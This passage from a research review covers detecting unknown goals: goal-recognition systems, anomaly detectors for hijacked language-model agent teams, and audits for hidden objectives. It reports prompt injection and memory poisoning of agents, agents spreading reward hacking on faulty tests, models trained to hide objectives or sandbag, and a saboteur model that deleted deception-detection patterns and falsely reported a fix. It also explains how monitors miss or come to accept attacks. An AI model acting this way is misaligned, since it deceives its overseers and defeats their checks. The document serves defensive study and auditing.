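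These results did not hold in every environment. In the 2025 comparison that included the parking lot, GC-AURA was 84 to 98 percent accurate with the robot arm but only 53 percent accurate in the parking lot. In the two mazes it scored 22 and 25 percent, close to chance for about five goals. Its accuracy in the parking lot and mazes was the same whether it saw the first 30 percent of the actions or all of them. The shared policy had probably not learned to pursue the different goals there, which would explain why seeing more actions did not help.

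A second system, Meta-AURA, is built for new environments as well as new goals. It uses meta-learning, which trains a policy on many related tasks so that a small amount of further training can adapt it to a new one. In the maze experiment, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky trained the policy on mazes from 6 by 6 to 9 by 9 squares, varying the walls and goals. They then trained it further for each goal in an 11 by 11 maze with four rooms.

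| Test of Meta-AURA | Further training per goal | DRACO's training per goal | Share of actions observed | Average F-score, Meta-AURA / DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two goals | 100 iterations | 350 iterations | 10% | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Grid, three goals | 100 iterations | 350 iterations | 10% | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Maze, two or three goals | 500 iterations | 1,000 iterations | 1% | 0.90 / 0.40 |
| Maze, two or three goals | 500 iterations | 1,000 iterations | 3% | 1.00 / 0.90 |

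In the grid, both methods scored perfectly when 30 percent of the actions were visible. Each figure is based on ten problems for each number of goals, so an F-score of 0.90 seems to mean one mistake in ten. Meta-AURA also needs a simulator for its initial training, and the new environment must have the same kinds of states and actions as the old ones.

### Announced and concealed goals

All these systems need someone to provide the new goal. GRAML needs an example of it, and the AURA systems need a description that their policies can use. Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML by using each new goal in a set as the true one in turn, so the correct answer was always in the set. CASA could ask its user to demonstrate a missing goal, but a monitor cannot rely on a hidden saboteur to do so.

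Fast adaptation is more useful after someone has discovered the sabotage. If investigators find out that a robot was heading for the sprinkler valve, they can give GRAML the record of its actions as an example. Within minutes, they could start using GRAML to look for other robots with the same goal. This would not have stopped the first robot, but it could limit the damage if several were involved.

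Designers can also add harmful goals to the recognizer's list before anyone pursues them. Shamir and Mirsky found that a planner took about 75 seconds to generate examples for each goal in the grids. At that rate, 20 outcomes that would hurt the team would take 25 minutes. However, a longer list can reduce accuracy, since GRAML's accuracy in the parking lot fell as the number of goals increased.

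GC-AURA also allows an approach that its designers did not test. Because its policy accepts any point within the arm's reach as a goal, an observer could score a dense grid of points instead of a supplied list. Points 10 cm apart in a cube one meter wide would give roughly 1,000 candidates without any further training, and one of them would be close to whatever point in the cube a saboteur was reaching for. But this works only if the policy's input can describe the goal, and coordinates can specify a valve's position but not a plan to slow the team down.

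### Whether distance could reveal a concealed goal

GRAML always returns the closest goal, even if none is close. A designer could set a minimum similarity and have the system raise an alarm when no goal reaches it.

Suppose GRAML has examples of restocking and charging, and honest trips usually have a similarity of about 0.8 to the right example. A saboteur's embedding differs from the restocking example by a total of 3 and from the charging example by 5. The similarities are 0.05 and 0.007, so GRAML returns restocking. If the two similarities were scaled to add up to one, like posteriors, restocking would get 0.88 and look like a good match. Like residuals, the original similarities don't have to add up to one, so both can be low at once.

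Some evidence suggests that the learned distances could work this way. Shamir and Mirsky examined embeddings of paths to maze goals that were not among the base goals. Paths to the same new goal tended to have similar embeddings, even when the paths looked quite different. They also compared paths to one new goal with examples of the others. A recognizer would have to rely on such comparisons if it lacked an example of the right goal. But the researchers did not set a threshold for unknown goals or measure how many it would detect and how many false alarms it would cause.

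*SelEx* (2024), a paper on recognizing new categories of images, cites several methods that similarly detect unknown categories by measuring an item's distance from a set of known prototypes. Goals may be harder to separate than images because agents with different goals often begin the same way. A robot heading for the valve may closely match the restocking example until it leaves the usual route.

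GRAML's training could also make a new goal hard to detect. The network learns only the differences that help it tell the base goals apart, so if those goals are all destinations, its embeddings may not reflect what an agent does along the way. A robot that shuts the valve and then delivers its stock could have almost the same embedding as one that only delivers stock. Shamir and Mirsky warn that the system may fail to recognize goals in regions that the base goals do not cover well, which is also where reliable detection of unknown goals would matter most.

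Differences between large distances may also mean little. For two sequences with different goals, the training penalty is −ln(1 − similarity), which is about 0.05 at a similarity of 0.05 and 0.007 at a similarity of 0.007. Both penalties are so small that training does little to push the embeddings further apart. The more distant of two unfamiliar sequences therefore may not be the more suspicious one.

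*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) measures fit with probabilities instead of distances. The system learns how pedestrians and vehicles move toward a destination, reconstructs a likely path to each candidate, and uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the paths fit the observations. Like GC-AURA, it takes coordinates as input, so the list of candidates can change without retraining. It assumes that the true destination is on the list. It is designed to stay uncertain while several candidates fit, whereas older filtering methods can become confident in a wrong one too early. This uncertainty does not indicate that a goal is missing. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian at an intersection could be heading for either of two exits, and the system should remain uncertain until the person turns.

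### Learning how agents actually behave

Any alarm based on poor fit will also flag honest agents with unusual habits. GRAIL, the system that learned a walker's preference for the route through the park, addresses this by training on demonstrations of each goal. Its simplest version learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Two other versions train a policy until a second network can no longer reliably distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. Given a new sequence, GRAIL computes the average squared difference between the observed actions and those each goal's policy would take, and returns the goal with the smallest average.

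Besides GRAIL's large gain on habitual routes, Elhadad and colleagues report that its F1 score was up to 0.4 higher than DRACO's when the robot arm's movements contained random noise, and typically 0.1 to 0.3 higher when agents in a grid made pointless turns. But GRAIL did not always score highest. With two goals and a tenth of the path visible, the older Q-learning method scored 0.83, while the three versions of GRAIL scored between 0.53 and 0.80. The simplest version needed seven demonstrations of each goal and, in the grid, about five seconds of training per goal, compared with 300 seconds for Q-learning.

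Learning an agent's habits could remove a false residual. Suppose an honest warehouse robot nearly always takes the second-ranked action on its way to the packing station, perhaps to avoid a rough patch of floor. The original model of restocking gives that action a probability of 0.2, so the robot has the same residual as the saboteur, 0.74 nats per step. A model trained on the robot's past trips might give its usual action a probability of 0.9 and the other three 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. The usual action then has a surprise of only 0.11 nats, less than the average of 0.43 that this model predicts, so the residual disappears. If a saboteur took one of the actions with probability 0.04, the surprise would be 3.22 nats, about 2.8 more than expected, which would make the saboteur easier to notice than under the original model.

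GRAIL would need some changes before it could do this. Its score measures the size of prediction errors, not a probability, so a designer would have to find out how large those errors usually are for honest agents. In the robot-arm experiments, Elhadad and colleagues set aside 50 demonstrations per goal for testing. With that many honest examples, one false alarm is a rate of 2 percent, so they could not confirm a much lower rate. The training demonstrations must also come from honest agents. If a saboteur always passed the valve while the system was collecting examples of restocking, GRAIL would learn that detour as a normal part of restocking.

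Elhadad and colleagues write that recognizing goals outside GRAIL's list would require additional tools, such as novelty detection, goal discovery or generating hypotheses during observation. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) distinguishes detection from discovery for learning systems in general. A novelty detector decides whether an input is known or unknown, while novelty discovery groups similar unknown inputs. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) similarly treats defining a new class as a separate step after detection.

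Discovery works best when the same new behavior appears repeatedly, as it would if many honest robots started using an unannounced packing station. But a saboteur may need to reach the valve only once, which would leave no similar cases to learn from. The detector would then have to raise the alarm based on a single unexplained trip.

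## Flagging unknown attacks in teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents also need detectors that work without examples of sabotage. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next, often by calling software tools such as a database or a mail client. Agents in a team exchange messages, so an attacker who takes over a few of them can mislead the rest. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that needs no list of attackers' goals. It learns only from teams that are not under attack and flags members whose messages look out of place.

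### How BlindGuard scores a team

In the tests, each agent answers a question, reads the answers of the agents linked to it (its neighbors), and answers again, for three rounds. BlindGuard converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each agent, it then joins three vectors: the agent's own, a weighted average of its neighbors' vectors, and the average for the whole team. A small neural network turns the result into a compact representation, z. The neighbors' average helps expose an agent that disagrees with those around it, and the team's average helps when several attackers are neighbors and agree with one another.

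To train this network without real attacks, BlindGuard creates artificial anomalies. It picks some normal agents at random and shifts their vectors:

altered vector = x + α · |x| · u,

where x is the original vector, |x| is its length, u is a random direction and α is 0.8. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to x, so the altered vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 to the original. (This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Training makes the representations of normal agents similar to one another and different from those of the altered agents. The noise doesn't represent any particular goal, but the method assumes that an attack noticeably changes the meaning of an agent's answers.

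Once trained, BlindGuard gives agent i the score

score(i) = −(1/N) · Σ similarity(z[i], z[j]),

where the sum runs over all N agents in the team. It then cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores. An agent is therefore unusual only by comparison with its current teammates.

### Detection with and without labeled attacks

Miao and colleagues took over three agents in each team. They tested teams linked in a chain, in a tree, in a star with one central agent, and at random. They attacked agents by adding misleading instructions to their prompts (prompt injection), exploiting the software they use (tool attacks), or planting false information in their memory (memory poisoning). The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

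The table gives the AUC averaged over the four structures. The AUC is the probability that a compromised agent gets a higher score than an honest one, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Attack | BlindGuard | Best of three other detectors trained without labels | G-Safeguard, trained on labeled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, commonsense questions | 78.9% | 52.9% | 99.7% |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 85.2% | 60.2% | 98.9% |
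| Prompt injection, math problems | 68.7% | 68.9% | 98.7% |
| Tool attacks | 86.3% | 88.8% | 99.6% |
| Memory poisoning, commonsense questions | 74.7% | 67.0% | 95.1% |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG test | 82.7% | 65.0% | 99.7% |

BlindGuard was much better than the other unsupervised detectors on some attacks, but not on math problems or tool attacks. G-Safeguard, the supervised detector, did far better than all of them because it had trained on labeled attacks. In the comparison closest to the case of an unlisted goal, Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory poisoning. Its AUC fell to between 60 and 64 percent, while the AUC of BlindGuard, which trained without labels, was between 73 and 79 percent.

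Training BlindGuard's network helped only slightly in detecting memory poisoning on commonsense questions. Comparing the agents' original vectors gave an AUC of 71 to 75 percent, and BlindGuard's was 73 to 76 percent. For prompt injection, training raised the AUC by 7 to 20 points in three structures and lowered it by about 3 points in the random one.

BlindGuard also had an advantage that a real monitor would lack, because it always flagged the three highest-scoring agents and the researchers knew that there were three attackers. In a team with no attackers, the same rule would flag three honest agents every time. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on such teams and found that cutting the links hardly changed the accuracy of the team's answers, so its mistakes may do little harm. They also tried flagging every agent above a fixed score. This version limited the spread of most attacks about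 as well, but against memory poisoning in the star and random structures it left 15 to 16 percent of agents giving bad answers, compared with about 9 percent under the top-three rule. They report no false-alarm rate for this version.

To help some attackers blend in, the researchers gave them the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while defending a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76 and 84 percent, but it missed some attackers that kept to the subject. On a question about the chance that a student would have to turn in his homework, for example, it missed compromised agents that added plausible remarks, such as that substitute teachers often still collect it. It also flagged honest agents that set out their calculations in an unusual format.

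### Checking the order and meaning of an agent's steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent's actions with its own past behavior instead of its teammates' messages. It uses records of the agent's tool calls to build something like the surveillance system's library of normal plans. One test agent directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up symptom keywords, uses a tool to find suitable departments, and retrieves a checklist from each.

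TraceAegis first identifies which tools come before others and which can be used in either order. An agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might consult orthopedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse. TraceAegis splits the record into a separate path to each department, so it treats either order as normal. A language model then summarizes the conditions for each path, such as knee or arm pain for orthopedics.

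TraceAegis flags a new record if it contains an unfamiliar path. If every path is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check even though the sequence of tools is normal.

The researchers collected 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal records for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles a company's purchase requests. Half of the abnormal records contained unfamiliar, malicious sequences, and half contained familiar sequences that made no sense in context. The results depended heavily on which language model TraceAegis used. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that the test used about 300 of the benign records in each scenario.

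| Language model | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: false alarms | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

When DeepSeek-V3 judged the records without TraceAegis, it caught only 78 percent of the clinic anomalies and 76 percent of the purchasing ones, with false-alarm rates of 5 and 4 percent. With TraceAegis, it caught all 150 unfamiliar purchasing sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences that made no sense. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had altered. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for that exercise.

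A new job for the agent would require a new library. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that TraceAegis needs labeled templates for each scenario. An agent that reached a harmful goal through familiar steps under the usual conditions would also pass both checks.

### Tests on unfamiliar attacks and tools

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of such detectors, including the one for TraceAegis. In the tests that mixed normal and abnormal samples, 16 to 86 percent of samples were attacks or anomalies, far more than most organizations would see. Based on the DeepSeek-V3 results, if 2 percent of records were abnormal, about 37 percent of TraceAegis's clinic alarms and about 21 percent of its purchasing alarms would be genuine. The TraceAegis evaluation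 also did not test what happens when tasks or tools change.

Abbasi and colleagues tested this by training five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic records, and testing them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real agents. All five had an AUC between 47 and 52 percent, no better than chance. One of them, which reads the text of each record, had scored 99.9 percent on AgentDrift, and a version trained on AgentDojo scored 99.6 percent on AgentDojo. The detector had learned accidental clues. On AgentDrift, for instance, "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the benign training records but only 5 percent of the attacked ones.

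Even within AgentDrift, when the researchers hid tool names so that about half of the tool calls looked unfamiliar, a detector that used tool names lost its advantage over one that ignored them. The same might happen without any attack if a company replaced half of its software.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested detectors on attacks that included harmful instructions disguised as ordinary queries. Graph-based detectors, a family that includes BlindGuard, had an F1 score of 0.72 in teams that worked in rounds but only 0.38 in teams whose members worked at their own pace, probably because these detectors rely on messages arriving in a regular order.

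Xu and colleagues' own detector, AcMAS, scored 0.94 and 0.93. It uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. AcMAS averages the activations from honest runs and flags an agent whose activations point in a direction too different from that average. This can reveal an attack even when the wording of a message looks normal, but it requires access to the model's activations, which companies that access a model over the internet usually lack.

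### What an alarm reveals about a goal

None of these scores identifies an objective, and a correct alarm doesn't imply a harmful one. In TraceAegis's category of familiar but senseless sequences, for example, some of the clinic anomalies came from a faulty tool that recommended psychiatry for back pain. The alarm was correct because something had gone wrong, but an agent that followed the recommendation was still trying to help the patient.

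An honest agent can also look unusual because another agent has misled it. *INFA-Guard* (2026) treats this spread from agent to agent as a kind of infection and designs its defense around it. Containing an attack may not depend much on knowing who started it. In one star-shaped team, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the center, but cutting that agent's outgoing links still stopped a wrong answer from reaching the others. That flag would be a poor reason to punish the agent or conclude that it was a saboteur.

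AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that Abbasi and colleagues also tested, checks goals more directly. It gives a language model the original request and a list of what the agent has done, and the model judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. This is similar to measuring a residual for a single candidate goal, the assigned one. AlignmentCheck requires no list of harmful goals and no training on attacks.

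Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck had an AUC of 93 percent on AgentDojo, where their trained detectors had failed. That figure may be optimistic because Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on that benchmark. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor flagged 88 percent of the hijacked runs and 4 percent of the benign ones. On AgentDrift, it flagged 87 percent of the attacked records and 31 percent of the unattacked ones. If 2 percent of runs were hijacked, about 32 percent of its alarms would be correct at the AgentDojo rates and 5 percent at the AgentDrift rates.

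Checking whether an action serves the assigned goal seems to work better in new settings than learning what attacks or normal records look like. But hijacked agents are a favorable case for this check, because the attacker's instruction often has nothing to do with the user's request. A saboteur could choose harmful actions that also advance the assigned task. Even when AlignmentCheck correctly raises an alarm, it doesn't identify the other goal.

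An attacker's goal can remain uncertain after the attack is discovered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scoring them, not to steal answer keys. The investigators inferred this from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included written reasoning. For the analysis, they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

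### When cheating becomes normal

A detector that compares agents with their teammates also assumes that most of the team behaves well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how quickly this can stop being true. The agents in this study wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code just to return the answer that the faulty test expected, and required agents to report a task they could not complete.

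Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a shared record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

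Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

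Vaid did not test any anomaly detectors, but BlindGuard's formula suggests what would happen to its scores. Suppose that two cheaters, or two honest agents, have an average similarity of s, that a cheater and an honest agent have a lower similarity of d, and that a share p of a large team cheats. The average cheater's score then exceeds the average honest agent's by

(1 − 2p) · (s − d).

When 11 percent of agents cheat, the gap is 0.78 · (s − d). At 30 percent it is 0.40 · (s − d), about half as large. It disappears at 50 percent, and above that honest agents get the higher scores. If Claude Opus 5.5 worked in a team where most of the others cheated, its honest report could be the one flagged. Real cheaters might resemble one another less than this calculation assumes, since those in Vaid's first experiment each wrote original code.

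BlindGuard can avoid some of this by acting after the first round of answers, before bad answers spread. By the third round in Vaid's networks, most of the cheaters would be agents that had probably learned to cheat from others, so flagging them would not identify the planted agent. Knowing who cheated first would help, but some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had.

A detector that updates its definition of normal can also come to accept attacks as normal. In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS can update its average after each round, giving 70 percent of the weight to the old average and 30 percent to the agents it has just judged normal. After three updates, the original honest runs have 34 percent of the weight, so cheaters that escape detection gradually make later cheating look more normal. TraceAegis adds new relationships between tools to its library as it processes more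 records, but never removes old ones. If a forbidden shortcut got into its normal records, the shortcut would stay in the library until someone rebuilt the library.

Judging work by a fixed rule avoids this drift. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code itself and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had.

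## Audits that search a language model for an objective nobody has named

An anomaly detector can flag an agent without identifying its goal. In an alignment audit, investigators also try to identify the goal. They examine a language model for hidden or unintended behavior, usually before its developer releases it, and can question the model as often as time allows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret objective and gave it to four teams of researchers, who did not know the objective and had no list of candidates. Three teams identified the objective.

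### An objective or a set of habits

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting how highly people would rate them. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a language model can get high scores by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their model to exploit such errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the procedure on an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

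They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalize health advice that includes seeing a doctor. They then collected several answers to each of many questions, counted how many errors each answer exploited, and trained the model to favor answers with the highest counts. (Marks and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning at this stage.) Finally, they had Anthropic's model Claude try to make the model reveal its objective, and trained the model to prefer answers that kept the objective hidden.

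The second stage left out five of the errors, which helps to distinguish an objective from a set of habits. A model that aimed for a high reward would also exploit these five, which it knew only from the documents, while a model that had only learned separate habits would have no reason to. After the second stage, the replicated model did exploit the five errors more often. But another version, trained to imitate high-scoring answers, exploited the familiar errors more often and the other five less often than before. An auditor who only listed odd behaviors might not have noticed this difference. The researchers suspect that imperfect filtering of the training data taught the second version to leave the five errors alone.

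A stricter test used preferences that appeared in none of the training documents. Each prompt contained several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as one for bullet points, and asked a question about another article. A model that pursues reward should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to a reward model than when it attributes it to a mathematician. In the original model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the replicated model, it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The replicated model may therefore have learned something narrower than a general tendency to pursue reward.

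### From odd remarks to a hypothesis

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, had an automated investigator audit Marks and colleagues' model. Anthropic has published the record of one run it counts as a win. The investigator was a version of Claude that could question the model and search its training data. It was not given the objective, but its instructions stated that the model had intentional alignment issues and had trained against a reward model.

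The investigator began with ordinary questions. The model quoted Jane Austen when asked to describe itself, recommended movies when asked about the weather, and mentioned the population of the United States when asked the time. It also gave 2 + 2 as 4.0. By turn 31, counting each message and tool call as a turn, the investigator had guessed that a reward model had favored such additions and that the model made them to increase its reward.

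This hypothesis predicted irrelevant additions on other topics too, and the model's next answers contained them. The model suggested putting chocolate in chili when asked about cooking, and recommended films about animals when asked how to spell "cat". These answers only weakly supported the hypothesis, because a model with many separate habits would have given them too. The investigator then settled on a narrower theory, that the reward model favored commercial interests such as banks and sellers of bottled water.

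At turn 127, the auditor searched the training data for recommendations of bottled water. The search returned documents about errors in reward models, and further searches found more than 170 references to a fictional Oxford study that described the habits the auditor had recorded. The documents also described dozens of other habits, such as breaking Python's naming conventions. These documents were much stronger evidence because they connected habits that had seemed unrelated.

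Yet the investigator then abandoned its earlier guess about reward and concluded that the model was imitating behavior described in fabricated training material. Its final report, written after 780 turns, listed 139 behaviors, some as ordinary as giving several examples where one would do. The investigator had identified the source of the behavior but not the model's goal. The test with news articles would have been useful here, because a model that merely imitated its documents would probably respond the same way whether a new preference was attributed to a reward model or a mathematician.

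Bricken and colleagues report that a single investigator succeeded in only 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42 percent. At the single-investigator rate, four independent runs would have a 43 percent chance of including at least one success, so with many runs, the harder part may be recognizing which one is right. Both reported rates could be optimistic, because the researchers also used this game to develop the investigator.

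### Evidence beyond the model's answers

Training a model to hide its objective makes direct questioning much less useful. In the replication, Claude's questions often produced confessions after the first two training stages but almost never after the third, even when Claude had been given the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect techniques. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other has it continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original model, the first technique revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. On the replicated model, both rates were close to zero after the third stage. The model still exploited the errors, so its behavior remained a source of clues.

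The researchers then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into features that people can try to interpret. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model quoted a population, added a needless decimal point, recommended a movie or encouraged someone to vote. It also responded to the training documents about reward-model errors. This suggests that the habits have a common cause, which is hard to establish from the model's answers alone. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew the objective when they found it. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

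Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning the original game. Outside auditors may not have the access needed for either. Searching the data also works only if the objective left a trace there, as it did here in hundreds of documents.

### Success rates on 56 models

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, criticizes early auditing games for using only a handful of specially built models, too few to show how well a method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

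Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior by training some models on 40,000 documents that described it and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit the behavior. Before this second step, models trained on documents admitted it on about 51 percent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations admitted it on about 9 percent. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

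The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools and could name ten possible behaviors per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right.

All the tools in the table supplemented ordinary chat. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, outside the format of a conversation, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes a varied set of inputs, and the investigator receives all the results.

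| Additional tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

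The best tools needed no access to the model's internal workings. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Steering a model toward honesty was harmful overall, partly because the model then often claimed faults it did not have.

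How the researchers planted the behavior affected the success rate at least as much as which tool was used. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents with weaker concealment and 22.2 percent for models trained on demonstrations with stronger concealment. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Assisted text completion succeeded 87 and 83 percent of the time on the two groups trained on documents, which, given its overall average, implies a rate of only about 31 percent on the others.

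This difference suggests that the best tools work partly by recovering traces of the training data. For example, the model that praised Anthropic researchers treated everyone else normally, so ordinary chat rarely exposed it. When it had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different companies and identified the behavior in 14 of 16 attempts on one version and 15 of 16 on another. This technique might not reveal an objective that arose without such distinctive training examples.

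The investigator also failed to use some of the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Difficulty thinking of the right hypothesis also kept most observers of the word game from guessing "chump" until the last step.

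Newer methods try to make hidden behavior easier to see. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares an altered model with a reference model and amplifies the differences, which can expose words the altered model would rarely produce otherwise. This requires a suitable reference model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this exposed hidden behaviors without the auditor knowing what triggers them, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

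### When some of the models are innocent

Auditors in these games know that something is hidden in the model, so they can treat every oddity as a clue, whereas a real auditor may be examining a harmless model. In AuditBench, they have no reason to guess cautiously, since every model has a planted behavior and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included benign models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to test for false alarms. Two of their five models were sandbaggers, meaning that they concealed their abilities on some tests. The other three were benign, but the researchers had trained them to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models.

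In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which helped the auditors find the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have gotten by flagging every model. The models' odd habits often didn't come from a hidden aim, and treating them as evidence of one made the audit worse.

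In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models, deleted the patterns the program used to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed. A human auditor working with an automated one correctly identified all five models within two hours.

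On its own, the automated auditor singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and it almost always recognized sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But its overall report left out the evidence against the other two saboteurs, and their average scores were no higher than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved at times. The human auditor found the missing evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. This test was easier than looking for an unlisted goal, because the auditor knew to look for sabotage. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide their sabotage, and one of them referred to its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning.

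### How planted objectives differ from natural ones

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small, interpretable part of its internals, whereas an accidental objective might be more diffuse. An accidental objective might also lack anything like the 40,000 documents that made some AuditBench models easy to audit.

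But planting can also make an objective harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that because they trained sandbagging directly into their models, the models did not have to reason about it, which left auditors no written reasoning to inspect. A model that developed its own strategy might reveal it while thinking through a problem. It might also adapt to an auditor's methods, which these models could not do. The success rates therefore don't reliably indicate how often an audit would find a natural objective, and they could be too high or too low.

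Most of AuditBench also tests whether an investigator can recognize a behavior, such as always flattering users or inventing citations, without having to explain why the model does it. This is simpler than finding an objective. Some of the behaviors, such as steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached, suggest a purpose. To show that a model has that purpose, an auditor would need to predict what it would do in a new situation, for example when flattery would drive a user away.

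### Asking many times and watching once

An auditor can put the same model in the same situation repeatedly, change one detail and compare the results, whereas the warehouse recognizer may see only one trip to the valve. Suppose a saboteur acts on its goal in one relevant situation out of 100. A single test has a 1 percent chance of catching this, while 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. Sabotage in a simulated test also does no damage.

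As with other probes, this advantage shrinks if the model can recognize a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how closely Petri's conversations resemble real use. In audits for reward hacking, giving Petri system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the average realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but did not significantly change how often models cheated. The more realistic tests did not uncover a hidden tendency to cheat in these models, though many of the conversations could still be distinguished from real ones.

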